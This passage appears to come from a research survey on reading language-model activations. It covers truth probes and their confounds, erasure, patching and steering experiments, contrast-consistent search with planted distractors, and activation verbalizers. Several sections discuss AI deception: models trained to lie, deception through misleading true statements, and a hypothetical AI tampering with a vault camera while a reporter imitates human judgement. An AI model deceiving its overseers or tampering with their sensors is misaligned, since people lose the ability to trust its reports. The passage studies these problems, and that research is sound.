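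In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving argue that many models built for testing lie detectors were never shown to believe the opposite of what they said, which makes both good and bad results hard to interpret. They trained 13 models whose written reasoning reveals the hidden belief. Detectors worked better on more capable models when a prompt asked for the lie, but every detector that used activations did much worse when the lying came from training.

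A perfect truth probe would still miss some deception. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, found that some open models reliably deceive using statements that are misleading but not false. A working truth probe should label those statements true.

### When the groups share a confound

Whether a held-out test breaks a confound depends on how the researcher draws the groups. Garg tested text classifiers on two of the published datasets of places and dates. For entertainment works, the split held out all of a creator's titles together, and spelling predicted their dates poorly (R² = 0.16). For New York City, the split held out whole complexes of buildings or sites, but the spelling cues still worked, probably because they recur in many complexes. When the original researchers held out whole boroughs, their probes did only slightly better than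 chance.

Levinstein and Herrmann argue that some confounds will survive any choice of held-out groups. A researcher needs labels to train and test a truth probe, so every group consists of statements people can confidently label. Properties such as "true and commonly believed" or "true and easy to verify online" match truth on nearly all of these statements. The statements that would separate these properties from truth are often ones nobody can label. Quirky models avoid part of this difficulty because the experimenters know the answers and decide where the model will be wrong, but using these models doesn't separate truth from every related property.

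### Few groups and selective reporting

The amount of evidence depends more on the number of groups than on the number of examples. In the invented example, the length probe's held-out scores are 95, 95, 50 and 20. Their average of 65 has a standard error of about 18 points, so it is compatible with both chance and the truth probe's 80. Collecting a million more statements from the same four datasets would barely reduce the standard error, because most of the variation is between datasets.

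Choosing a layer or probe by its score on the held-out group also inflates that score. Levinstein and Herrmann kept the most accurate of ten probes for each dataset and layer. If luck makes accuracy vary with a standard deviation of 3 points, the best of ten will score about 4.6 points above the average. That difference is too small to explain a drop of more than 40 points on negated facts, but it could easily account for a modest success.

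Mallen and colleagues avoided this by choosing the layer using only data like the training data. They took the earliest layer whose AUROC margin above chance was at least 95 percent of the best layer's. They preferred early layers because transfer had become less predictable in later ones. Since this preference came partly from transfer results, a new set of models would be a cleaner test of the rule.

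### When a real representation doesn't transfer

A failed transfer doesn't prove that the model lacks the property. In the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2, true and false statements separate clearly in both number datasets, but in opposite directions. A probe trained on "larger than" therefore scores 0.07 on "smaller than". Reversing its answers would give 0.93, so the activations do distinguish true statements from false ones. In the 70-billion-parameter model, true and false statements separate along a common direction in both datasets.

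The smaller model may represent which number is larger instead of whether the statement is true, or it may represent truth differently for each kind of sentence. But a probe trained on both datasets reached 0.97 on translations, so the same model also contains a direction that works more widely. Training on one dataset had not given the probe enough information to find that direction. When a probe fails to transfer, a researcher should therefore add another group to the training data and test on a new one before concluding that the groups have nothing in common.

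## Interventions on the model

A model may not use a property even if a probe for it works on every held-out group. For example, the two-bit model that stores the exclusive-or as a third number might output only a. Changing the stored exclusive-or would then never change the output.

Larger models also encode information that their task doesn't require. Ravichander and colleagues trained models to compare sentences using data in which one property, such as verb tense or whether the subject was plural, was irrelevant to the task. Probes recovered the property about as well from these models as from models trained on a sample of ordinary data. The result held even when they trained the word vectors from scratch, so pretrained vectors can't explain it.

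To test whether a model uses a property, a researcher changes the activations and compares the model's behaviour with a prediction. They can erase the property, copy its value from another input, or push the activations towards a particular value. If the behaviour changes as predicted, the model's later computation depends on something they changed. But almost any large change can damage a model, so each method needs a control that changes the activations without targeting the property.

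### Erasing a property

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, erased grammatical properties from BERT's final layer:

1. Train a linear probe for the property.
2. Remove the directions the probe uses. For one direction v of length one, this replaces the activations x with x − (v·x)v.
3. Repeat with new probes until none beats guessing the most common label by more than one point.
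4. Let BERT predict words from what remains.

The control removes the same number of random directions. Without any removal, BERT's word accuracy was about 94 percent.

| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy before erasure | Word accuracy after erasure | Word accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 738 | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, fine | 585 | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
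| Part of speech, coarse | 264 | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name | 133 | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of phrase | 22 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Probe accuracy predicted these effects poorly. Its rank correlation with them was about 0.09, although six properties are too few to estimate it well.

Elazar and colleagues conclude that dependency labels are important for predicting words, but their control gives that conclusion little support. Erasing the labels lowered BERT's word-prediction accuracy by 87 points, and removing the same number of random directions lowered it by 82, because either way only 30 of 768 dimensions remained. The evidence for coarse parts of speech is much better, since erasing them lowered accuracy by 32 points and random removal lowered it by only 4.

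In a second experiment, BERT had to predict masked words, and its errors also changed in the expected way. Erasing coarse parts of speech reduced its accuracy on determiners from 82 percent to 17 percent, whereas accuracy was 84 percent after random removal. Among 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, the number that BERT replaced with nouns or verbs rose from 200 to 3,982. General damage to the model would not easily explain this specific shift toward nouns and verbs.

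Erasure can remove too much, because a probe also uses features that merely correlate with its property. Removing random directions doesn't control for this. Elazar and colleagues therefore gave the correct labels back to the model and fine-tuned its output layer. Word accuracy returned to at least 92 percent for every property except dependency labels. For those it reached only 74 percent, so erasing them had also removed other useful information.

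Erasure can also remove too little, because this method removes only what a linear probe can detect. After the researchers erased coarse parts of speech from any one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers were only 6 to 13 points less accurate than usual. The later layers had rebuilt most of the property from information the erasure had missed.

### Copying activations between inputs

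In activation patching, a researcher runs the model on input A, saves some of its activations, and substitutes them for the corresponding activations during a run on input B. Patching can also copy only the component along a unit vector v, by replacing x_B with x_B + (v·x_A − v·x_B)v. Suitable controls copy the component along a random direction or take the activations from an unrelated input.

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) used patching to study whether language models plan a rhyme before starting the second line of a couplet. They first trained probes to predict the rhyming word the model would later write. In the largest model of each of three families, a probe on the line break did clearly better than one on the first word of the new line. This might suggest that all three models plan the rhyme at the line break.

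They then copied activations from a prompt whose first line ended in a word such as "fear" into a prompt ending in a word such as "fright". The table gives the percentage of second lines that rhymed with the first prompt's word after they patched every layer at one position.

| Model | Patched at the last word | Patched at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 85 | 67 |
| Qwen3-32B | 76 | 1 |
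| Llama-3.1-70B | 75 | 2 |

Only Gemma relied on the line break. In the other two models, changing the information the probe had found barely affected the rhyme. Ma and Rui note that the line break may simply collect information about the previous word that no later step uses.

Two controls replaced the last word's activations in Gemma and Qwen with zeros or with activations from a sentence about the weather. Almost no lines then rhymed with the other word, so general disruption does not explain the effect. In Gemma, patching five attention heads, the components that move information between words, produced most of the effect at the line break, while patching random sets of heads produced none. These experiments used only five pairs of prompts, but a larger experiment that added directions instead of copying activations found the same difference between the models.

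### Adding a direction

Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the activations, replacing x with x + αv. If v comes from a probe, this tests whether the model's behaviour changes with the property the probe predicts. The control adds a random vector of the same length. In 768 dimensions, a random vector typically has about 4 percent of its length along any given direction, so the control can show whether adding a vector of that length disrupts the model in general, but not whether v works through a correlated property.

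The network trained on Othello moves allows a more exact test, because the rules determine which moves should become legal when a disc changes colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a nonlinear probe to classify squares as black, white or empty. They then adjusted the network's activations by gradient descent until the probe decoded a board with one square changed. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) instead added a linear probe's direction for the player's own disc, an opponent's disc or an empty square to the activations.

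For an altered board with N legal moves, they compared those moves with the network's top N predictions and counted as errors both the legal moves it missed and the illegal moves it predicted. The table gives the average number of errors over 1,000 positions.

| Change to the board | No intervention | Nonlinear probe | Linear direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a disc | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Remove a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

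The baseline here is no intervention rather than an intervention along a random direction. The lack of a random control matters less than it would for BERT, because random damage is unlikely to produce almost exactly the legal moves for a slightly different board. The results are strong evidence that the network uses information about the board.

The interventions are weaker evidence about how the network stores the board, because the two methods describe the board differently but flip discs about equally well. Nanda and colleagues also found that late in the game, the network often identified the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where probes could recover the whole board. Editing the board still worked in these positions, so the network may combine the board with simpler shortcuts.

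### When the map does the computation

Some researchers train the intervention itself. In distributed alignment search, they propose an algorithm and train a map that rearranges the network's activations into parts, one for each step of the algorithm. They copy a part from one input to another, convert the result back into activations, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. The share of outputs that match the predictions is the interchange intervention accuracy. Because the researchers train the map to produce the predicted outputs, the map rather than the network may supply the algorithm.

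The theorem by Sutter and colleagues that any network can be mapped onto any algorithm shows how far this can go. It has five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
2. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
3. Every layer has some activations that would lead to each possible output.
4. The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps.
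5. The network already solves the task.

Roughly, the second assumption lets an unrestricted map recover the inputs from the activations and compute the algorithm's output. The third lets it produce activations that make the network give that output. The last assumption limits the theorem to algorithms that give the same outputs as the network, but these are the explanations a researcher wants to choose between.

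In experiments, flexible maps also succeeded on networks that could not do the task. Sutter and colleagues tested models on naming which of two people receives something. A nonlinear map reached 100 percent interchange accuracy on untrained Pythia models of every size tested. Linear maps came close to this only on the fully trained model, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's own over the course of training. But they sometimes scored higher than the model, so a linear map may also learn part of the task.

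The theorem guarantees that a map exists, but not that it will work on new inputs. The map did badly when the training and test sentences used different names, so holding out names would have exposed this failure. Using only linear maps also helps, but only if models store the relevant information linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that no pretrained large language model was known to use a nonlinear representation of a causal variable, though small recurrent networks do. Most studies search with linear maps, so they could easily have missed one.

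### When a single direction misleads

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that patching even one linear direction can mislead. In their simplest example, a network turns an input x into the three numbers (x, 0, x) and outputs twice the second number plus the third, so it always returns x. The first number has no effect on the output. The second could affect it but is always zero, so they call it dormant. The table shows what happens when a researcher patches from an input of 5 into an input of 1.

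| Patched | Activations | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First number | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second number | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third number | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The last patch works as well as patching the third number, which normally carries the signal. The patch uses the difference in the first number to change the second, creating a route to the output that the network never uses on its own.

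They found a similar effect in GPT-2 on the task with two names. They used distributed alignment search to find two directions for the order of the names. One was in a feed-forward block that earlier work had found unimportant for this task, and the other was in the residual stream, the running total that every layer reads and adds to. The table gives the percentage reduction in the model's preference for the correct name. A value above 100 means the model came to prefer the wrong name on average.

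| Patched | Feed-forward block | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted direction | 46.7 | 140.7 |
| Fitted direction without its disconnected part | 13.5 | 127.5 |
| All activations there | −8 | 123.6 |

In the feed-forward block, most of the effect disappeared when the researchers removed the part of the direction that can't affect the output. Patching the whole block slightly strengthened the correct answer. Testing on held-out sentences with new names, objects, places and templates did not reveal the problem. The researchers could even find a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the block's weights with random numbers, so a successful patch there is little evidence that the block learned anything about name order.

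Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that removing the disconnected part can make a genuine direction look misleading. In the three-number network, they apply this test to the third number and get an output of 1.8 instead of 5. But their calculation leaves the direction shortened. Rescaling it to length one, as Makelov and colleagues' definition of patching requires, brings the output back to 5. The misleading direction also gives 5, so this example can't show whether the test works in larger networks.

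Wu and colleagues' other objections are stronger. Patching the feed-forward direction made GPT-2 choose the wrong name in only 4.2 percent of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often share a signal, so a partial effect can still matter. In an experiment on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues point out that such a direction may simply force one answer.

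Wu and colleagues also argue that a direction like this can reveal real structure, since a block may contain two signals that normally cancel. Makelov and colleagues agree that this is possible but think it unlikely in every block where such directions exist. The result with random weights supports Makelov and colleagues. The two groups agree about the residual stream, where the direction Wu and colleagues fitted changed the answer in about 70 percent of cases.

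### When an intervention has no effect

If an intervention does not change the outputs tested, then that intervention alone was not enough to affect them. Suppose a model stores the same bit in two places and outputs 1 if either copy is 1. Setting one copy to 0 never changes the output, although the model reads both. The rhyming experiment has a similar limitation, because patching the line break left the original rhyme word in place. Qwen and Llama might still use the information at the line break if they could not read that word.

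The result also depends on the inputs and the layer. Erasing information about phrase endings from BERT's final layer did no harm when BERT could see the word it had to predict. When the word was masked, the erasure lowered BERT's accuracy by 1.5 points, compared with 0.4 for random removal. With masked words, erasure did the most damage in the sixth layer.

A null result is more informative if the same method works elsewhere in the same model. In Qwen and Llama, patching the last word changed the rhyme about three-quarters of the time, so a general failure of patching does not explain the near-zero effect at the line break.

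## Planted distractors and the search for truth without labels

The truth probes described so far were trained on statements that people had labelled. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes how this could fail when a model has information that its labellers lack. In its example, an AI runs a vault's security system to protect a diamond. The AI predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible plan, and people approve plans whose predicted video looks good. Some plans produce a good video by tampering with the camera, and the model must take the tampering into account to predict that video correctly. The developers therefore train a readout, called a reporter, that uses the model's internal computation to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

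The reporter is trained on scenes simple enough for people to judge, and two very different reporters would fit this data equally well. A direct translator converts the model's own information into an answer, while a human simulator predicts what a person would conclude from the video. The two reporters agree on every scene that people judge correctly, and disagree when the tampering is too subtle for a person to notice. If the labels contain human mistakes, training favours the human simulator, because it reproduces them. Testing on held-out scenes doesn't help, since people have to label those too.

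### Contrast-consistent search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to avoid this problem by training without labels. They reasoned that truth obeys logical rules that few other features of a model would obey. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), uses the rule that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

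1. Turn each question into a contrast pair, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" (x⁺) and "Are cats mammals? No" (x⁻).
2. Run both statements through the model and record the activations.
3. Subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" statements from each "Yes" statement, and do the same for the "No" statements. Without this normalisation, the clearest difference within each pair would be its last word.
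4. Train a linear probe that gives each statement a probability p of being true, minimising the average over all pairs of

loss = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The first term is the consistency loss, which is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by always giving 0.5, so the second term, the confidence loss, rewards making one of the two probabilities small. The probe's answer to the question is the average of p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻), and anything above 0.5 counts as yes.

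| p(x⁺) | p(x⁻) | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.85, yes |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.15, no |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5, undecided |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 | 0.5, undecided |

The first two rows have the same loss but opposite answers, so the loss can't determine which of the probe's two classes is "true". Burns and colleagues tried both assignments and kept the one that was more accurate on the test set, so the labels still supplied one bit of information.

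Across ten datasets and five models, CCS averaged 71.2 percent accuracy, compared with 67.2 percent for the models' own answers and 83.7 percent for probes trained with labels. Burns and colleagues also put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. This lowered the accuracy of UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, while CCS went from 82.1 to 83.8. This suggests CCS found information that the model's answers didn't reflect. But correctly answered questions had a similar effect on the models, so the prefix may have lowered UnifiedQA's accuracy only by making the prompt unusual. CCS also lost 7.5 points when it used activations from the part of UnifiedQA that writes the answer.

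*What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* (Roger, 2023) added a baseline missing from the original experiments, an untrained probe with random weights. Choosing the better of the two labellings guarantees at least 50 percent accuracy, but these probes scored well above that, although CCS did better still. Much of CCS's success must therefore come from the contrast pairs and the normalisation, which leave truth as one of the few large differences within each pair.

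### Why any classification can satisfy the loss

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can minimize the loss without tracking truth. Let h be any rule that assigns each question q a 0 or a 1, such as whether the question has an even number of letters. A probe with p(x⁺) = h(q) and p(x⁻) = 1 − h(q) has a consistency loss of [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0. Its confidence loss is 0 because one of the two probabilities is always 0. The probe therefore minimizes the loss while answering every question with h(q).

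Farquhar and colleagues' second theorem covers imperfect probes. Given any probe and any arbitrary rule, they replace both of the probe's probabilities with 1 − p wherever the probe and the rule disagree. This flips the probe's answer without changing the consistency loss. The confidence loss can change under the original formula (0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8, which lowers it from 0.04 to 0.01), so they use a symmetrical version that treats p and 1 − p alike. With that version, every probe has a counterpart that follows the arbitrary rule and has the same loss, so a low loss alone is not evidence that a probe has found truth.

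The theorems prove that such probes exist, but not that a linear probe can express them or that training will find them. With only a few hundred training questions, a linear probe often can express them, because it has more activations to use than answers to fit. GPT-J, one of the models Burns and colleagues tested, has 4,096 activations per layer.

Roger found that CCS probes overfitted their training questions. On test questions, their loss was sometimes higher than 0.2, the loss a probe would get by giving every statement a probability of 0.4. They often rated both statements in a pair true or both false. Their answers could still be accurate, because CCS averages the first statement's probability with one minus the second's, and this average can fall on the right side of 0.5 even when one of the two probabilities is badly wrong. So CCS probes can answer questions well without having the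 consistency that was supposed to identify truth.

### The experiments with distractors

Farquhar and colleagues then tested what training finds in practice, mostly using Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. They compared CCS with two simpler methods that also use contrast pairs. Principal component analysis (PCA) takes the direction along which the differences within pairs vary most, and k-means sorts the pairs into two clusters. They ran each method from 50 random starting points.

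In the first experiment, the task was to tell whether a film review was positive or negative. The researchers added the word "Banana" to the end of half the prompts, chosen at random, and "Shed" to the rest. All three methods fell to about 50 percent accuracy on the reviews. PCA and k-means instead accurately separated the prompts by the added word, and many of the CCS probes did so with 100 percent accuracy.

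The second experiment replaced the random words with an opinion. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert whom everyone copies, and stated that Alice thought the review was positive or negative, again at random. The methods predicted Alice's opinion but did poorly at predicting the review's actual sentiment. An instruction-tuned model gave an equally clear result only when the prompt repeated Alice's opinion several times. Farquhar and colleagues note that the probes may have detected only whether the word "positive" or "negative" in Alice's opinion matched the one at the end of the statement, rather than what Alice believed.

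The third experiment did not state the opinion. The task was to identify the topic of a text, and half of the texts were about companies. In the examples at the start of the prompt, Alice answered correctly except on companies, where she gave wrong answers because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer on companies while doing well on other topics. PCA and k-means stayed mostly accurate.

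In the fourth experiment, Farquhar and colleagues varied the prompt instead of planting a distractor. They used questions that invite common misconceptions and compared three prompts: a plain one, one asking for literal answers that avoid myths, and one that added a fictional professor who follows these instructions. The methods were more accurate with the instructions, especially PCA and k-means. In other models, the differences were less systematic.

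### How a random word survives normalisation

Both statements in a pair end with the same word, so a CCS probe that gave "Banana" statements a high probability would rate both true and have a high loss. In *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) suggest that a probe can still detect "Banana" because the model also encodes combinations of features, such as the exclusive-or of the answer and the random word. They cite evidence that models do this.

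| Random word | Answer in the statement | Exclusive-or | After normalisation | After normalising each word separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banana | positive | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Banana | negative | 1 | +0.5 | 0 |
| Shed | positive | 1 | +0.5 | 0 |
| Shed | negative | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |

The exclusive-or averages 0.5 over the "positive" statements and 0.5 over the "negative" ones, so the ordinary normalisation doesn't remove it. A probe that uses it gives opposite answers within every pair, as the loss requires, but its answer to the question depends only on the random word. In the discussion of Farquhar and colleagues' post about their paper, one participant pointed out that the truth of a statement has the same form, since it depends on whether the answer matches the review. Normalising over the whole dataset therefore can't remove the exclusive-or without also removing truth.

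The last column of the table suggests a remedy, which Laurito and colleagues call cluster normalisation. They average the two activations in each pair, group similar pairs with a clustering algorithm, and normalise each group separately. If the groups match the random words, this removes the distractor. The truth signal remains because each group contains both positive and negative reviews. The table below gives accuracy for Mistral-7B without and then with cluster normalisation.

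| Prompt | Probe with labels | CCS | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 0.94 | 0.53; 0.77 | 0.51; 0.81 |
| Alice's stated opinion | 0.85 | 0.56; 0.77 | 0.68; 0.69 |
| Misconceptions, plain | 0.81 | 0.66; 0.65 | 0.66; 0.66 |
| Misconceptions, literal | 0.81 | 0.73; 0.74 | 0.79; 0.79 |
| Misconceptions, professor | 0.81 | 0.76; 0.76 | 0.79; 0.79 |

The probes trained with labels did well throughout, so the distractors didn't remove the information about sentiment. Cluster normalisation recovered much of the accuracy lost to random words but didn't change the effect of prompt wording. The probe trained with labels scored 0.81 with all three prompts, so the wording effect can't be due to missing information either. Instead, the wording seems to change how prominent the answer is.

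Laurito and colleagues generally found weaker distraction than Farquhar and colleagues did. In Mistral, only a few CCS probes tracked Alice's stated opinion, although most probes still did poorly on the reviews. The experiment on companies did not replicate in any of the three models they tried, so it is the least secure of the four results.

### Does the consistency loss matter?

PCA has no explicit consistency loss, yet it averaged 70.1 percent accuracy in Burns and colleagues' own experiments, 1.1 points below CCS. Farquhar and colleagues credit Scott Emmons with pointing out that contrast pairs and standard methods therefore account for most of CCS's accuracy. They also found that CCS and PCA gave the same answer more often than two independent methods with the same accuracies would.

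PCA doesn't ignore consistency completely, though. Let X and Y be the positions of a pair's two statements along some direction. Normalisation makes their averages zero, so the variance that PCA maximises is

Var(X − Y) = E[X²] + E[Y²] − 2E[XY]

The first two terms are large when the statements lie far from the centre, which resembles confidence. The last term adds to the variance when X and Y have opposite signs, which resembles consistency. CCS and PCA therefore tend to pick out similar directions, those of whichever feature differs most within the pairs. The researcher partly decides which feature that is by choosing the questions, the prompt and the normalisation.

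### Could truth be one of a few candidates?

Burns has argued that a method like CCS need not identify truth by itself, because if only a few features in a model behave like truth, researchers could list them all and work out which one is the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that the list would be short. Representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict text from the internet, and each set of beliefs could be about as consistent as the model's own.

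Roger's results don't settle the objection, which requires features that give conflicting answers about what is true. Roger trained a CCS probe, then trained more, each with a direction perpendicular to the earlier ones, until there were 20. Accuracy declined only slightly, and for UnifiedQA the second probe scored 91 percent compared with 92 for the first. Combinations of these directions also tend to work, so Roger estimates that choosing the right one would take at least 20 bits of information. But the 20 probes mostly give the same correct answers, so they could be noisy copies of one signal.

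Direct evidence of such rivals is scarce. Farquhar and colleagues report in their post that they tried to make CCS find the mistaken beliefs associated with a political stance, but got only inconsistent probes with low accuracy. Most of them still gave their original hypothesis a probability of 90 to 95 percent. They also thought CCS was more than 95 percent likely not to help directly with alignment, and unsupervised consistency methods in general 70 percent likely not to. They would change their minds if someone showed that a model stores its own knowledge differently from that of the people it simulates. One commenter objected that a model like Chinchilla, trained only to predict human text, may have no knowledge of its own in this sense.

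### Distractors in more natural data

The banana and Alice experiments show that these methods can find an irrelevant feature instead of the right answer. They are poor evidence of how often this happens in ordinary data, because the researchers planted features that were prominent, split evenly between two values, and independent of the right answer.

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested more methods on a wider range of data. Besides CCS and PCA, they tried asking Llama 3.1 directly and using bootstrapped prompting, which repeatedly feeds the model's own answers back to it as examples. They also trained a probe on an easy labelled task, deciding which of two numbers is larger, and applied it to the harder tasks.

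The researchers began with planted features. Each item paired a correct and an incorrect solution to a school maths problem, and they altered the prompt or one of the solutions at random.

| Feature | Change | Effect on accuracy for most methods |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | The prompt says a professor gave the same answer as one solution | Fell by more than 10 points |
| Punctuation | One solution has extra exclamation marks, question marks and full stops | Changed by less than 5 points |
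| Tense | One solution is in the past or future tense | Changed by less than 2 points |

Planting a feature is therefore not enough to make a method find it instead of truth. The feature also has to be prominent to the model, and Canavan and colleagues suggest that agreement with a professor is more prominent than tense. Unlike the other features, the professor's answer would normally be evidence about what is true. If the model treated it as evidence, even a method that reported the model's beliefs perfectly might lose accuracy.

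Two other tests used features already in the data. One dataset contained political statements labeled for factual accuracy and political leaning, and the two labels were uncorrelated. With a prompt about whether a statement was correct, almost every method's answers matched leaning better than accuracy. On comments from news sites, most methods detected toxicity at least as well as sexual explicitness, even with a prompt about explicitness. These results are better evidence about natural data, although the researchers chose datasets in which they expected competing features. The model also had only 8 billion parameters and answered without written reasoning. If it couldn't determine whether a political claim was true, leaning may have been the only strong feature available.

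The opposite problem occurs when the wanted feature isn't prominent. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) introduced a newer method that searches for labels the model can predict from one another, and tested it on pairs of poems in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. As expected, the method did no better than guessing, because nothing in the model connects the sun with the quality of a poem.

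### Combining methods

Canavan and colleagues tried two ways to make the methods more reliable. First, they combined up to 256 random probes or principal components, in case some of them had found truth. They either reversed each probe that disagreed with the majority or gave more weight to probes that did well on the number comparisons. Second, they trained a single probe on the CCS loss for the hard task and on the labels for the easy one.

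Both helped in some cases. On the political statements, only combinations of principal components gave answers that matched the facts better than they matched the statements' political leaning. They didn't have the same advantage on the news comments, and no method did well on every test. Cluster normalisation didn't appreciably improve results on the maths problems with a professor. Farquhar and colleagues had feared that better methods would avoid crude distractors but still confuse the model's knowledge with someone else's opinion, and the professor is a distractor of that kind.

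### When most answers are the same

The normalisation in CCS assumes that about half of the answers are yes, which nobody can check without labels. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* explains why this matters. Suppose a model stores +1 for each true statement and −1 for each false one, and the right answer to 99 of 100 questions is yes. The "Yes" statements then average 0.98 and the "No" statements −0.98. After normalisation, the difference within a pair is 0.04 for the 99 questions and −3.96 for the remaining question. The variance due to truth is 96 percent lower than with balanced answers, so another feature can more easily dominate. If every answer is yes, normalisation removes the signal entirely. In practice, CCS got considerably worse on film reviews once the split reached 20 to 80, and on a logical implication dataset once it reached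 10 to 90.

This argument predicts the same damage whichever answer is more common. But when Canavan and colleagues varied the share of correct maths solutions in the training data, the damage was not the same. CCS and PCA did much worse when every solution was correct, as expected, but they did at least as well as with balanced data when every solution was wrong. This may be because some wrong solutions are more obviously wrong than others. If the model represents correctness by degree, those differences would remain after normalisation and still point towards truth.

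Canavan and colleagues also tested the methods on sequences of computer commands, some of which downloaded and ran malware. When at least 99 percent of the training sequences were safe, only the probe trained on number comparisons had an AUROC above 0.75, and only with the 70-billion-parameter Llama, where it reached 0.87. With the smaller Llama it reached 0.67. The other methods were already weak on balanced data, which the researchers attribute partly to prominent features such as length.

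This dataset also has a confound. A weaker model wrote at least one step in 58 percent of the safe sequences and in none of the malicious ones. A readout that detected those steps perfectly, and nothing about malware, would have an AUROC of 0.79. The confound can't fully explain the probe's 0.87, but it could explain the lower scores.

### Questions with no right answer

A good readout should be uncertain when the model has no answer to give. To test this, Canavan and colleagues mixed maths solutions with political value judgements, and measured how much of the variance in the truth scores came from the maths:

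relative confidence = ½ Var(maths scores) / Var(all scores)

If a probe scores maths statements −1 or +1 equally often and gives every political statement 0, its relative confidence is 100 percent. If political statements also score −1 or +1 equally often, relative confidence drops to 50 percent. If the probe then also shifts the two kinds of statement 4 points apart, it drops to 10 percent.

Some methods ranked the maths solutions well, with an AUROC above 0.8, but those without labels for the task all had a relative confidence below 60 percent. CCS mostly separated maths from politics, and bootstrapped prompting ended up rating all the politically liberal answers correct. Maths and politics are unusually easy to tell apart, as Canavan and colleagues acknowledge, so the CCS result may be weak evidence about more uniform data. Bootstrapped prompting's failure is more worrying, because its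 answers on politics looked just like confident answers to factual questions. The researchers could identify the mistake only because they knew which statements had no right answer, which someone using the method on questions beyond human knowledge would not know.

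## Language models that describe activations in words

A probe can only predict the property its labels record. A verbalizer is a language model that receives another model's activations and describes them in words, so a researcher can ask it almost anything. It will usually answer even if the activations contain nothing relevant, because it can draw on what it learned about the world before it received any activations.

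A language model that describes activations in words contains more knowledge of its own than any other readout, and shuffling labels doesn't remove that knowledge. A better control is to plant a fact in only one of the two models, either the one writing the descriptions or the one whose activations it describes.

### How verbalizers receive activations

Patchscopes, the simplest method, needs no training if the verbalizer is a copy of the target model. As *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) describes it, the researcher copies the activations at the last token of a text into the verbalizer as it processes an unfinished sentence, such as "The official currency of", and the verbalizer completes the sentence. The activations can go into any layer, and Li and colleagues tried every layer and counted Patchscopes as correct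 if any of the outputs contained the answer.

In latent interpretation tuning (LIT), researchers fine-tune the verbalizer on questions and answers about activations. The verbalizer receives one layer's activations for every token of the text and gives a single answer.

Activation oracles extend this training to about a million examples of several kinds. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, take the target's activations h at the last ten tokens of a prompt. The oracle's own prompt contains ten placeholder tokens and a question. At an early layer, they replace the oracle's activations r at each placeholder with

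r + s‖r‖ · h/‖h‖

where s is usually 1. This adds the direction of the target's activations, rescaled to the length of the oracle's own. The oracle and the target are the same language model with different small sets of added weights, so they share nearly all their knowledge.

### Answering from the text alone

Li and colleagues began with a benchmark from earlier work on verbalizers. Each item is a text, and the verbalizer has to name a fact related to something the text mentions, for example a country's currency or an athlete's sport. As a baseline, they gave the same language model the text and the question without the activations. They also trained a model to reconstruct the text from the activations and had an ordinary language model answer from the reconstruction. The table gives average accuracy over six kinds of fact.

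| Target and verbalizer | LIT | Patchscopes | Original text | Reconstructed text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8B | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Ministral, 8B | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.68 | 0.68 |

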